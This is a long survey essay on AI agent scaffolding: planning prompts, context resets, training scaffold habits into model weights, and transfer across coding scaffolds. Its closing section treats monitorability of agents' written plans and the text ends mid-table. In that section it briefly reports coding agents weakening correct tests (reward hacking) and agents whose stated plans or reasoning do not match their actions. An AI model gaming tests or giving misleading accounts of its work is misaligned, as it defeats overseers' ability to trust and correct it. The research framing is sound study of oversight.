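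Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the sprints were removed next. In a test build of a music production program, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator now checked the application after the build instead of after every sprint. It still found serious gaps: users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button captured no sound. Most builds had been near the limit of what the generator could do well alone with Opus 4.5, so the evaluator caught problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could comfortably handle more of the work alone, and on that work the evaluator only added cost.

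The engineer kept the planner because without it, the generator started building at once and produced an application with fewer features. The logs of the music program showed that the generator could plan an application's design well, but it planned a less ambitious application when it had only a short request. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious, and giving the generator the same instruction might have worked as well.

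So the scaffold still included a plan for what to build, but no longer divided the work into steps. This fits the earlier suggestion that a plan stays useful when it contains choices that a capable model could not infer from the task. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the scaffold also regularly inserted the specification into the generator's and evaluator's sessions.

Anthropic's account adds to the experiments by giving a reason for each part of the scaffolding. Anthropic built the resets to stop one specific habit, so it was clear when they were no longer needed. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found only afterwards that their to-do list had mostly kept a weak model from stopping early. The account doesn't measure whether sprints help Opus 4.6 less than Opus 4.5, because the model, the sprints, the timing of the evaluation and the application all changed between the two demonstrations.

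### Asking the model to think first

OpenAI's prompting guides changed in a similar way. *Using GPT-4.1*, the guide to a model from April 2025, suggests telling an agent that it must "plan extensively before each function call". Prompting the model to plan this way raised its pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4%. The guide also recommends reminding the agent to keep going until the problem is solved and to look things up instead of guessing. All three reminders together raised an internal score by close to 20%. If the effects simply add up, planning accounts for about a fifth of the total, which would fit Fan and colleagues' evidence on persistence.

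GPT-4.1 does not reason internally before it acts, and OpenAI describes the prompted plan as the model "thinking out loud". The company gave nearly the opposite advice for its reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which compares GPT-4.1 with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, tells developers not to ask reasoning models to "think step by step", because they already do and the instruction can sometimes make them perform worse. OpenAI offered both kinds of model when it wrote this guide, so its advice differed because of how the models worked and not only because of their age. This supports the earlier concern about Starace's GAIA results, which came from models with reasoning turned off.

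Anthropic's "think" tool went through the same change within nine months. Anthropic introduced it on 20 March 2025 in *The "think" tool* (Anthropic, 2025). Willison's *The "think" tool* (2025) shows from the tool's definition that the model writes a thought and the scaffold appends it to the log. The tool fetches no information and changes nothing else. Claude already had a built-in reasoning mode, called extended thinking, but it ran before the model began its answer. The "think" tool let Claude stop and reason in the middle of a task, after another tool had returned new information.

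The Decoder reported that Claude, given the tool and an optimised prompt, did 54% better than the baseline on simulated airline customer service. The gain on software tasks was only 1.6%. If the prompt also helped, the airline figure overstates the tool's own effect.

In its advice for the Claude 4 models, also from 2025, Anthropic still suggested a prompt telling them to reflect on each result and plan the next step, although they could think between tool calls without a special tool. On 15 December 2025, Anthropic added a note to its original post recommending extended thinking, which needs no separate tool, over the "think" tool "in most cases", because it gave similar benefits with better performance.

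### Advice for the models of 2026

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, the guide to a coding model from early 2026, tells developers to remove every prompt that asks the model to communicate a plan at the start, because such prompts can make it stop before the work is finished. This appears to reverse the advice for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's recommended prompt still includes a planning tool. The model should skip the tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks. On the rest, it should update the plan after each step and account for every item before finishing. The guide therefore advises against announcing a plan to the user, but gives no evidence that keeping a plan had stopped helping.

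OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* goes further. It says that many old prompts spell out too many steps because earlier models went off track more easily. With GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Prompt Engineering in the GPT-5.5 Era*), the same detail can distract the model and keep it from finding a better route. OpenAI advises developers to describe the result they want, the limits on the work and when to stop, and to set out the steps only when the exact path matters.

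Three months later, OpenAI gave figures for this kind of advice in *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide that Vaughan (2026), in *Outcome-First Prompting*, dates to 9 July. OpenAI reports that in a sample of its own coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut tokens by 41% to 66%. It treats these ranges as a rough guide. They are also limited evidence about plans in particular, because the advice concerns repeated instructions, unnecessary examples and long tool descriptions. Older models might have done better without some of that text too. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, as Anthropic's engineer ended up doing after the radical cut failed.

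By autumn 2026, planning prompts had disappeared from OpenAI's general advice for its leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as generally better than its predecessors at staying coherent during long tasks. Its suggested prompts cover when to ask questions, how much work to delegate and how much to test. In *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to models from November, one sample prompt tells the model to carry out a plan instead of ending its turn with one.

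The instruction to keep going lasted longer. GPT-4.1 needed it to avoid handing control back to the user after each reply, as a chatbot would. The GPT-6.2 guide still includes an instruction to persist until the task is complete, but for a different reason. When a request is unclear, the newer models may pause to ask the user a question or wait for confirmation. A developer who saw only that the instruction was still there might wrongly conclude that the models still had the original weakness.

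Anthropic has also loosened its instructions. Claude Code's early prompts contained firm rules to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, even though the rules did not suit every case. For the Claude 5 models, Anthropic now prefers to leave more to the model's judgement. Its current general guide, *Prompting best practices*, covers Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and begins with how individual models' behaviour differs. Because of these differences, advice that suits one model may not suit another released a few months later.

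Agents still use plans when a person takes part in the work. For complex jobs in Codex, OpenAI recommends "Plan mode", in which the agent gathers information and asks the user questions before it changes any code. It also suggests a template file for plans on longer work. These plans can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request, which is useful however capable the model is. Benchmarks with no user cannot measure this benefit.

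Records also remain in use, though some have changed form. For long tasks with GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to make sure that compaction preserves completed actions, current assumptions, unresolved obstacles and the next goal. GPT-5.6 and later models can also reuse their reasoning from earlier turns. In the GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI warns that if an application edits earlier parts of the conversation, the model loses access to this stored reasoning, and may then give worse answers and use more tokens repeating work it has already done.

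### Whether scaffolding shrank or moved

One objection to these reports is that developers only replaced old scaffolding with new, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Anthropic dropped the resets from its application builder but added a planner and an evaluator, and the simplified version's work on the music program still took four hours and cost $124. Claude Code once relied on a single instruction file for memory and guidance, and now has separate features for memory, shared documents and reusable instructions. While OpenAI was recommending shorter prompts for GPT-5.6, it introduced a feature for running several subagents in parallel and another that lets the model write code to call its tools.

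Anthropic's engineer accepts the point and writes that the range of interesting scaffold designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. Better models solve some problems by themselves, but they also make harder tasks possible, and those tasks need new support. This rules out any simple claim that strong models need no scaffold, but a particular aid can still stop helping, as the resets did.

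Most of what developers removed, including the resets, the sprints and the step-by-step prompts, controlled how the model proceeded. Many of their additions instead give it information, tools, extra workers or an outside check. The planner is a partial exception because it adds a plan, but it leaves most of the technical approach to the generator.

In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic tries to avoid predicting which parts of the scaffolding will last. Its service stores a complete log of each session outside the context window, and a replaceable scaffold controls how much of the log the model receives. The service keeps the whole log because compaction and deletion discard material permanently, and nobody can be sure which details a later step will need. It is less clear how often agents need the full log, because Fan and colleagues' models rarely used a tool for retrieving old output and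 gained nothing from it.

Some parts of the scaffolding may also stay for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's skill. In *Agent Harness Design*, Anthropic recommends separate tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the scaffold can ask the user to confirm them and keep a clear log. But a mode tested in Claude Code reduces the need for such tools by having a second Claude judge whether each shell command is safe.

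Prabaker still sees a place for context resets, although the team's Opus 4.6 scaffold worked without them. Summaries lose detail and can drift from the facts over a long session, whichever model writes them. Wilson describes a cycle in which developers find a gap in what a model can do, add something to the scaffold to make up for it, improve the model in that area and then remove the addition. On this account, an aid becomes unnecessary partly because the company trained the model to do without it, so a model of similar general strength from another company might still need it.

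## How training puts planning and memory habits into the weights

A smaller gain from a planning or memory scaffold does not show that a new model has learned to do what the scaffold did, because other changes can also shrink the gain.

Suppose the to-do list for the Deepchem bug, which includes a reminder to check other places that use the function, helps an old model but not a new one. The new model may be more capable in general, so its first repair is right everywhere and a check would find nothing. It may have learned to check those places without a reminder. Or its developer may have trained it in one particular scaffold without a list, so it works best there and an added list disrupts its routine. The model has internalised the list only in the second case. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

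| Explanation | Success without the aid | Success in an unfamiliar scaffold | Behaviour without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability rose | Rises on many kinds of task | Rises | The model may succeed by a different route |
| The model learned the aid's behaviour | Rises where that behaviour matters | Rises, if the model can use the tools | The model does what the aid used to make it do |
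| The model expects one particular scaffold | Rises if training left the aid out, falls if training included it | Rises little, or falls | The model may call missing tools or wait for missing prompts |

A model can change in several of these ways at once. To tell the changes apart, researchers have to examine what the model does and test it in a scaffold that was not used in its training.

### From trajectories to weights

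The usual way to train a scaffold's behaviour into a model has four steps:

1. Developers run an agent in the scaffold on tasks that software can mark, such as bugs with tests.
2. They keep the trajectories that ended in success.
3. They fine-tune a model on these trajectories, which means adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to write the same text at each step.
4. They test the trained model without the scaffold.

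Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to whatever was in the context, so if every trajectory contains an instruction to write a plan, the model learns to plan when it sees that instruction. Developers who want it to plan unprompted can delete the instruction from the training data and keep the plans.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's weight in training, called its advantage, is (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *r* is its reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage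 is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Because the reward depends on the result, this method strengthens a planning habit only if attempts that include it succeed more often.

### Training a model to work without its scaffold

*Harness-Zero* started from the coded chemistry scaffold described earlier. The researchers wanted a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to keep the scaffold's benefits in a simple loop with only a command shell. Before training, the model solved 12% of the test tasks in that loop.

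They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 500 runs from each of several sources and tested every copy in the simple loop. In this comparison, they kept the failed runs. The table shows how often each source succeeded on the training tasks and how the resulting model did on 100 new tasks.

| Source of the training runs | Success of the source | Success of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the simple loop | 52.0% | 12% |
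| GPT-5.6 Sol in the coded scaffold | 62.0% | 3% |
| Small model in the coded scaffold | 39.4% | 12% |
| Small model in the simple loop, with a reviewer but no guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| The same, with a reviewer who has the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| The same, with a reviewer who has guidance from the coded scaffold | 59.4% | 30% |

Training the small model to copy GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the simple loop did not help. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in ways the small model cannot reproduce and rarely makes the mistakes that the small model needs to recover from. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the richer scaffold did harm, because the small model learned to depend on that scaffold. It kept calling tools that the simple loop lacks, and many runs reached the turn limit.

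In the method that worked, the small model proposes a step in the simple loop. Before the loop executes it, GPT-5.6 Sol compares the step with guidance adapted from the coded scaffold and either accepts it or makes the smallest possible correction. The correction has to be something the small model could do with the shell. For example, if the small model tries to finish too soon, GPT-5.6 Sol can substitute a script that checks the work. Only the accepted step and its result enter the transcript, so the training data contain the behaviour but not the guidance or the review.

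*Harness-Zero* also includes comparisons that rule out simpler explanations. The same strong reviewer did not help without the guidance, and neither did practice in the simple loop. Even a reviewer that had the answers taught the model little, because it encouraged shortcuts that the model could not use on new tasks.

For each of three kinds of task, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on filtered runs.

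| Tasks | Untrained, simple loop | Untrained, coded scaffold | Trained, simple loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| AppWorld | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained model did slightly better without the coded scaffold than the untrained model did with it. But it did worse in chemistry, where the scaffold supplies knowledge and software as well as working habits.

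Without the scaffold, the trained model also showed many of the habits that the scaffold produces. The researchers identified 28 habits, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it, and selected tasks on which the untrained model showed the habit only with the scaffold. The trained model showed the habit without the scaffold in 82.3% of these cases, averaged over the habits. It always checked molecules with chemistry software, but in AppWorld it retrieved all the pages of a result in only 21 of 53 cases. The untrained model scores zero on this measure only because of how the researchers chose the tasks. If it were rerun without the scaffold, it would probably show some of the habits by chance, so 82.3% somewhat overstates the effect of training.

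This is good evidence that a model can internalise working habits. However, the main results do not include the trained model with the coded scaffold restored, so they do not show whether the scaffold helps less after training. They also do not include an unfamiliar scaffold. The method does not readily cover context management, because the small model cannot shorten its own history with a shell command.

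### Removing written guidance and tools

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that after training, a model still needed its tools but no longer needed written guidance. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3.5-9B to repair bugs, and gave some copies guidance for each training task. The most useful guidance explained when and why a repair strategy works, without naming files or code. With that guidance removed after training, the model that had received it solved an average of 38.3% of tasks on three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for a model trained without guidance.

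Hints that nearly gave the answer raised success during training, but the model scored only 32.7% without them. They let the model skip finding the faulty code and deciding what to change, so it got less practice at both. As in *Harness-Zero*, the model learned little from successful runs produced with access to answers.

In the full version of the method, another model also wrote new tools and automatic reminders during training. Removing these lowered the trained agent's score by 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.7 on a multilingual version and 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Adding the same tools to a model trained without them raised its scores by only 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points. Training with the tools therefore increased the scaffold gain, whereas internalisation would have reduced it. The model had become better at using the tools and no worse at working alone, since without them it solved 52.8%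 of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 52.2% for the model trained without them.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the model's useful habit of testing its repairs. Later in training, it ran fewer tests, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. Tang and colleagues solved this by making the tool that prepares the patch run related tests automatically, which moved the work from the model into the scaffold. They trained each version only once and used a single small model, which they think may need such tools more than a larger one would.

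### Losses in an unfamiliar scaffold

Models can lose much of their trained skill when they move to another scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested fine-tuned open coding models and their base models in four scaffolds. The training trajectories for the Nebius and SWE-Lego models came from OpenHands, an open coding scaffold, while those for Nex-N1 came in several formats. The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified.

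| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 15.6% | 26.2% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost even more in OpenCode because it writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode cannot read. Nex-N1, which was trained on varied data, kept its score in Claude Code but still lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent.

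Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these losses, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points. But the base models also do worst in mini-SWE-agent. In log-odds, Qwen3-32B's score without fine-tuning falls more from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent (1.55) than the Nebius model's score does (1.35). The score of the Nebius model's own base model falls by only 0.73, so fine-tuning seems to have widened the gap in that case.

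Fine-tuning added 24.5 points to the Nebius model's base in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The model kept some of its new skill in every scaffold, but its gain in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest, was only about a quarter of its gain in OpenHands. These figures are approximate because the OpenHands scores for both models come from earlier reports.

Training can also make a model worse. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning in a scaffold designed with little effort. After the format of its tools changed greatly, the model scored 2.7, 10.8 points below the untrained model. Models trained this way invented plausible tool names. Training in a more carefully designed scaffold made the drop in score smaller.

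### Training on plans

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the performance lost when a model moves between scaffolds to planning. They distinguish explicit planning, in which the model writes a plan before it acts, from implicit planning, which covers the conventions a scaffold imposes at each turn, such as when to stop exploring and what to do after a failure. A model trained in one scaffold would learn that scaffold's mix of the two.

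In Claude Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could use up to 500 turns to explore the code, so part of the 15-point gain with Sonnet's plan may come from extra work on finding the bug.

To train the smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to plan, the researchers had GLM-4.7, a larger open model, write plans and carry them out in Claude Code. They kept 576 successful trajectories, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning phase alone and another on both planning and execution.

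| Training | Scaffold | Without a plan | With its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Code | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning phase | Claude Code | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Both phases | Claude Code | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| None | OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Both phases | OpenCode | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| None | Mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 37.2% |
| Both phases | Mini-SWE-agent | 39.2% | 42.4% |

After training, success in Claude Code without a plan rose by at least 10 points. The gain from writing a plan fell from 5.4 points to 3.0 after training on both phases, and to slightly below zero after training on plans alone. This pattern is what we would expect if the model had internalised planning. The model scored slightly higher in a newer version of Claude Code, so it had not merely memorised details of one release.

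The results in the other scaffolds are evidence against a general planning skill. Training raised success without a plan by only 1.6 and 3.8 points in those scaffolds, and the gain from writing a plan did not shrink. If the model had learned to plan for itself, a written plan should have helped it less there too. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on Claude Code. The small changes in the gain from a plan are uncertain, however, because each has a standard error of more than 4 points if the four success rates are independent.

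The planning-phase data may have taught more than planning. They contain about 25 turns per trajectory, and a planner in Claude Code may explore the code at length before it writes anything, so a model trained on these turns would also practice using Claude Code's tools. Thangarajah and colleagues accept that their gains come from both planning and general exposure to successful work. They leave controls, such as training on the execution phase alone or on bad plans, for later research.

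### Knowing the task and knowing the interface

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separately taught a model task competence, which is knowing what to do, and interface competence, which is being able to do it through a particular scaffold. To teach the task, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on successful runs from other scaffolds. To teach the interface, they gave it exact instructions to carry out in the target scaffold, such as listing the files and then creating a new file named after the first one listed, so it didn't have to work out what the task required.

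On a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, the untrained model succeeded 44.6% of the time. Its success rate fell to 8.5% after task training alone and to 32.5% after interface practice alone, but rose to 58.8% after both. On a medical records benchmark, the untrained model scored 3.7% in the target scaffold. It scored 2.0% after task training alone, 9.5% after interface practice alone and 34.4% after both.

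The model that scored 8.5% had learned something about the tasks but could not use it through the target interface. A collapse in performance in an unfamiliar scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the model's weights lack the skill. Some of the losses Thangarajah and colleagues found could disappear after a little practice with the new tools.

Fine-tuning in a single scaffold often damaged performance in others. In one case, the success rate with a different tool-call format fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. Reinforcement learning in one scaffold did not cause such losses in Lee and colleagues' experiments, possibly because it trained the model only on text the model had written, while their fine-tuning also trained it to predict the scaffold's messages. But the collapse in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* followed reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning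 does not always prevent these losses.

Familiarity also affects how much a model appears to gain from training. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B in each of four unmodified scaffolds, then tested each copy in the scaffold it had trained in. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 3.8% to 26.4% in Codex, from 29.8% to 34.6% in Claude Code, from 34.2% to 40.4% in Pi, and from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code.

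Xu and colleagues think the gain was largest in Codex because its tools were unfamiliar to the model. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 31 points to 14. The model may have narrowed it mostly by learning how to use Codex, rather than by learning to do the better scaffolds' work itself.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found more even gains with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at 57% or higher in all three scaffolds. It gained 6.4 points in OpenHands, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode.

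Training in several scaffolds might prevent a model from depending on any of them. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with some prior fine-tuning. Training in four scaffolds raised its average success rate in those scaffolds by less than a point and made no significant difference in an unfamiliar minimal scaffold. The choice among the four training scaffolds changed the success rate by 7.1 points. The model solved only about 6% of the tasks on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about capable agents.

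Leading models do not always score highest in their makers' scaffolds. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 57.1% in OpenHands and 49.2% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex. If these models were trained mainly in their makers' products, they did not become dependent on them the way the small open models did. Varying the scaffold during training is one possible reason, but it does not guarantee this result. Le and colleagues note that Kimi K3's developers did this, yet Kimi's scores in Li and colleagues' tests depended heavily on the scaffold.

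### Models that manage their own context

Fan and colleagues' scaffold shortens the history by fixed rules. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, instead trained models to decide when to shorten it and what to keep. The model can take an action that lists earlier steps to delete and includes a note to keep. Their scaffold then deletes those steps and leaves the note in the transcript, where the model can replace it later.

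When given this action, OpenAI's o3 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 sometimes ignored it, used it repeatedly, or lost track of the task afterwards. To collect better examples, Zhang and colleagues had the scaffold prompt DeepSeek-V3.1 to consider a memory action once its context reached 8,000 tokens, and force one with stricter messages above 16,000. They kept only the runs with correct answers, deleted the prompts, and fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models on what remained. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for success and −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens or 40 steps.

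On tests that combined several questions in one task, the trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 59.1% correctly. It was as accurate as a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that kept its whole history, while using a context about half as long on average. It was trained on at most three questions at once but tested on up to eight, so it had not just memorised a schedule for deleting text.

This model has internalised the scaffold's prompts, since it now decides without them when to write a note and what to put in it. The note is still text in the context window, and the scaffold still has to carry out the deletion. Similarly, the agent in EvoHarness-RL, an earlier system that *Harness-Zero* describes, learned to use an external workspace more selectively but still needed it.

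Training may not be the only way to get this behaviour. The subtitle of *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), "Eliciting Self-Managed Context via State Proprioception", suggests that models already have some of the ability and can use it when given information about their own state. If so, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 may have failed because they lacked that information rather than the skill.

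*Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from ordinary agents, argues that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how a user selects, summarises and adds to its earlier output, and is not a property of the language model. A model that edits its own history weakens this argument, because the model then chooses what to keep. The weights can hold a habit of making plans and notes, but the plan for a particular job and the list of failed repairs still have to be stored as text.

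### A test of whether coherence has moved

*Harness-Zero* shows that a model can learn specific procedures, and *Memory as Action* shows that it can learn when to take notes. The training experiments do not establish the broader claim that coherence has moved into the weights. Both papers used fairly short tasks. In chemistry, *Harness-Zero*'s trained model read an average of only about 15,000 tokens per task, which gave it little opportunity to drift from its goal. The largest model trained in any of these experiments has 35 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about how the leading closed models became more coherent.

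A better test would train two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on successful trajectories from a scaffold with a plan, after deleting the scaffold's planning prompts. They would train the other on the same number of successful trajectories for the same tasks, from the same scaffold without the plan. They would then run the original model and both trained copies with and without the plan, on tasks long enough that the original model loses track of what it is doing and hard enough that all three have room to improve.

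If general practice at the tasks explains the change, the gain from the plan should shrink by about the same amount in both copies. If the model has internalised planning, the gain should shrink more in the copy that trained on plans, and that copy should repeat fewer failed actions and forget fewer requirements when it works without a plan. This difference between the copies should also persist in an unfamiliar scaffold, after both have had the kind of interface practice Lee and colleagues used. If it disappears there, the model has probably adapted to a particular scaffold.

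Success rates would still not show whether the model keeps to one approach or simply finds a good next step each time. Researchers could test this by pausing some runs halfway, deleting every statement the agent has made about its plans, and leaving the original request, the files and the tool output in place. They would then continue each run several times. A model that has learned to keep to an approach should work out from the remaining evidence how far it had got, and resume the same approach more often than the copy trained without plans.

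Some runs should include an arbitrary early choice, such as between two equally good designs, made before the agent starts building either. The researchers then delete the record of that choice. If the agent still returns to the same design more often than chance and its usual preferences would predict, some trace of the plan has survived in the text or files.

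## What people can inspect when planning moves inside the model

A model's weights can encode a tendency to plan, but nobody can read them to find out what the agent will do next. If developers drop written plans because strong models succeed without them, supervisors lose a statement of what the agent is about to do. How much they lose depends on whether the plans were accurate and whether they influenced the agent's actions.

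### The argument for readable agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

In an influential argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that scaffolds make agents easier to inspect. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023), written when agents such as AutoGPT were new, describes agents whose parts each do a task that people understand and pass on their results in a form that people can read. People can then tell more easily what the whole system is doing and why, and they have more places to intervene. At each step, the model picks an action that a person would rate highly given the goal, so developers don't have to train it on a measurable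 score that it could exploit. Good scaffolding also lets developers reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker model. Christiano thinks a model is less likely to hide its aims if developers rely less on training a complex model from end to end. Christiano concludes that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on scaffolded agents instead of larger models.

Christiano accepts that the argument has little relevance to systems that developers optimise end to end, and much recent training is closer to that. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result of a whole run, so the reward doesn't require the text along the way to stay informative. The point about weaker models also applies less now that developers run very strong models in small scaffolds. Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (exploiting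 flaws in how success is scored). That looks too hopeful now that coding agents have weakened correct tests, as they did in *The Memory Trap*.

Another objection is that the plans and reasons an agent writes may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier work by Barez and others for this finding.

### Three properties of a written plan

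A plan helps people understand an agent if they can read it, it affects what the agent does, and it describes the agent's actual goal. A plan can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose an agent working on the Deepchem bug writes that it will find the faulty function, fix it, check the other places that use it and run the tests. Anyone who knows some programming can understand this plan. If the agent would have taken the same four steps without writing them down, the plan doesn't affect its actions but still predicts them accurately. If the agent takes all four steps but chooses its fix only to pass one particular test, the plan may guide its actions while leaving out the aim that matters most.

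| Property | How to test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People can read it | Show people the plan and ask them to predict the next actions | They may predict correctly even if the plan has no effect |
| It affects the actions | Delete or edit the plan, keep everything else the same, and continue the run | The effect may come from having more text or more time to think |
| It states the real aim | Compare the stated steps with the steps taken, or plant a reason for acting and see whether the text mentions it | The agent may take every stated step for an unstated reason, and a planted reason is only one of many possible influences |

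### Whether agents take the steps they state

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compares agents' stated plans with their actions. In one condition, the model writes a plan and then works in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker matches the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counts a plan as followed only if the agent took every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

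Across three open models and four benchmarks, agents fully followed their plans in 12% to 68% of runs. They followed long plans less often. On Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully followed 73% of its shortest plans, 39% of those with four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten. This drop could happen even if agents don't lose track of long plans, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent with a constant 80% chance of taking each step would fully follow 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans.

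The checker is also imprecise. On 100 runs, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). If people who can see both the plan and the actions often disagree about whether the agent followed the plan, comparing the two is not a simple way to supervise an agent.

Broad categories are much easier to judge. Liu and colleagues, who removed and altered SWE-agent's standard plan, sorted the agents' actions by that plan's four phases. On a sample of 320 actions, two annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly (0.99). They then gave each run three scores: the share of planned phases it included, the share that first appeared in the right order, and a score that drops when the agent adds unplanned phases. Compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores. A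 run that goes straight from finding the code to patching it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives a compliance of 0.63.

In these experiments, a written instruction did not always override a trained habit. When the plan told agents to patch the bug before writing a test to reproduce it, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test on easy bugs and followed the standard plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 complied less than the other models, yet it solved far fewer bugs without the plan. Poor compliance therefore does not prove that the plan had no effect.

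Agents' actions match their words more closely when they state only the next action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), models played poker and stated each decision in a fixed format before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When software instead inferred the decision from the free text, the mismatch appeared to be 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. These rates overstated the mismatch because the reasoning often mentions several options and the software picked the wrong one.

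The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In a further test, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance, needed only 16.7%, and restated a rule that required a raise, but then chose the more cautious option of calling. Misapplied rules like this made up a third of the errors Wang could classify, and 99.5% of these misapplications were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

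Haiku played more cautiously than a reader of its stated rule would have expected. Each cautious decision came with a reasonable justification, such as a "marginal" hand, so a reader can detect the bias only by comparing many stated rules with many decisions.

### Whether the text controls the action

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested how much a model's intermediate text influences its final answer by editing that text. Each model first filled in a structure, such as a checklist for grading a chemistry answer or a step-by-step trace of a short program, and then gave a final answer. The researchers changed the structure and asked for the answer again. In each task, a fixed rule turns the structure into an answer, so each edit implied exactly one new answer. The table shows how often the answers of six Qwen3 models matched the structure before and after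 the edit.

| Model size (parameters) | Chemistry checklist, before | After the edit | Program trace, before | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 billion | 92% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| 8 billion | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 14 billion | 82% | 77% | 54% | 27% |
| 32 billion | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| 235 billion | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

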